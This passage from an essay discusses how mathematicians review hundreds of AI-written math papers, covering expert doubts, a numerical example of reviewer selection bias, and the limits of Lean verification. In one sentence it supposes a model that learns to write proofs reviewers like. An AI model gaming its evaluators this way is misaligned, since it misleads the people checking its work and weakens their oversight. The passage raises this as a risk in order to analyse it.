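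Expert review of the rest is slow. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, who had questioned the formal statement of Erdős Problem 124, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one was formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought social review would always protect mathematics and never programs. In this case, the results arrived faster than people could discuss them, and proof-checking software had already verified a good part of them.

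Reviewers also face a selection problem that a sound checker doesn't have. In a hypothetical example, a model writes a proof for each of 4,000 problems, 300 of the proofs are correct, and a careful reviewer accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts 185 wrong proofs along with the 300 correct ones, so 38% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the model has learned to write proofs that reviewers like, the reviewer will accept more than 5% of the wrong ones. A checker that accepts one wrong proof in a million would probably accept none of the 3,700 wrong proofs.

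The Lean proofs establish less than the word "verified" may suggest. Techno-Science points out that a formalization does not show that a result is new or important. Someone who knows the subject also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. That is a much smaller job than checking the proof, since the statement may take up half a page and the proof hundreds. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the release includes a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. If there is a complete Lean proof, a mathematician who wants to rely on that result can check the definition of the function, the number 7/8 and the direction of the inequality in an afternoon. Without one, they have to read the whole argument or wait for others to do it.
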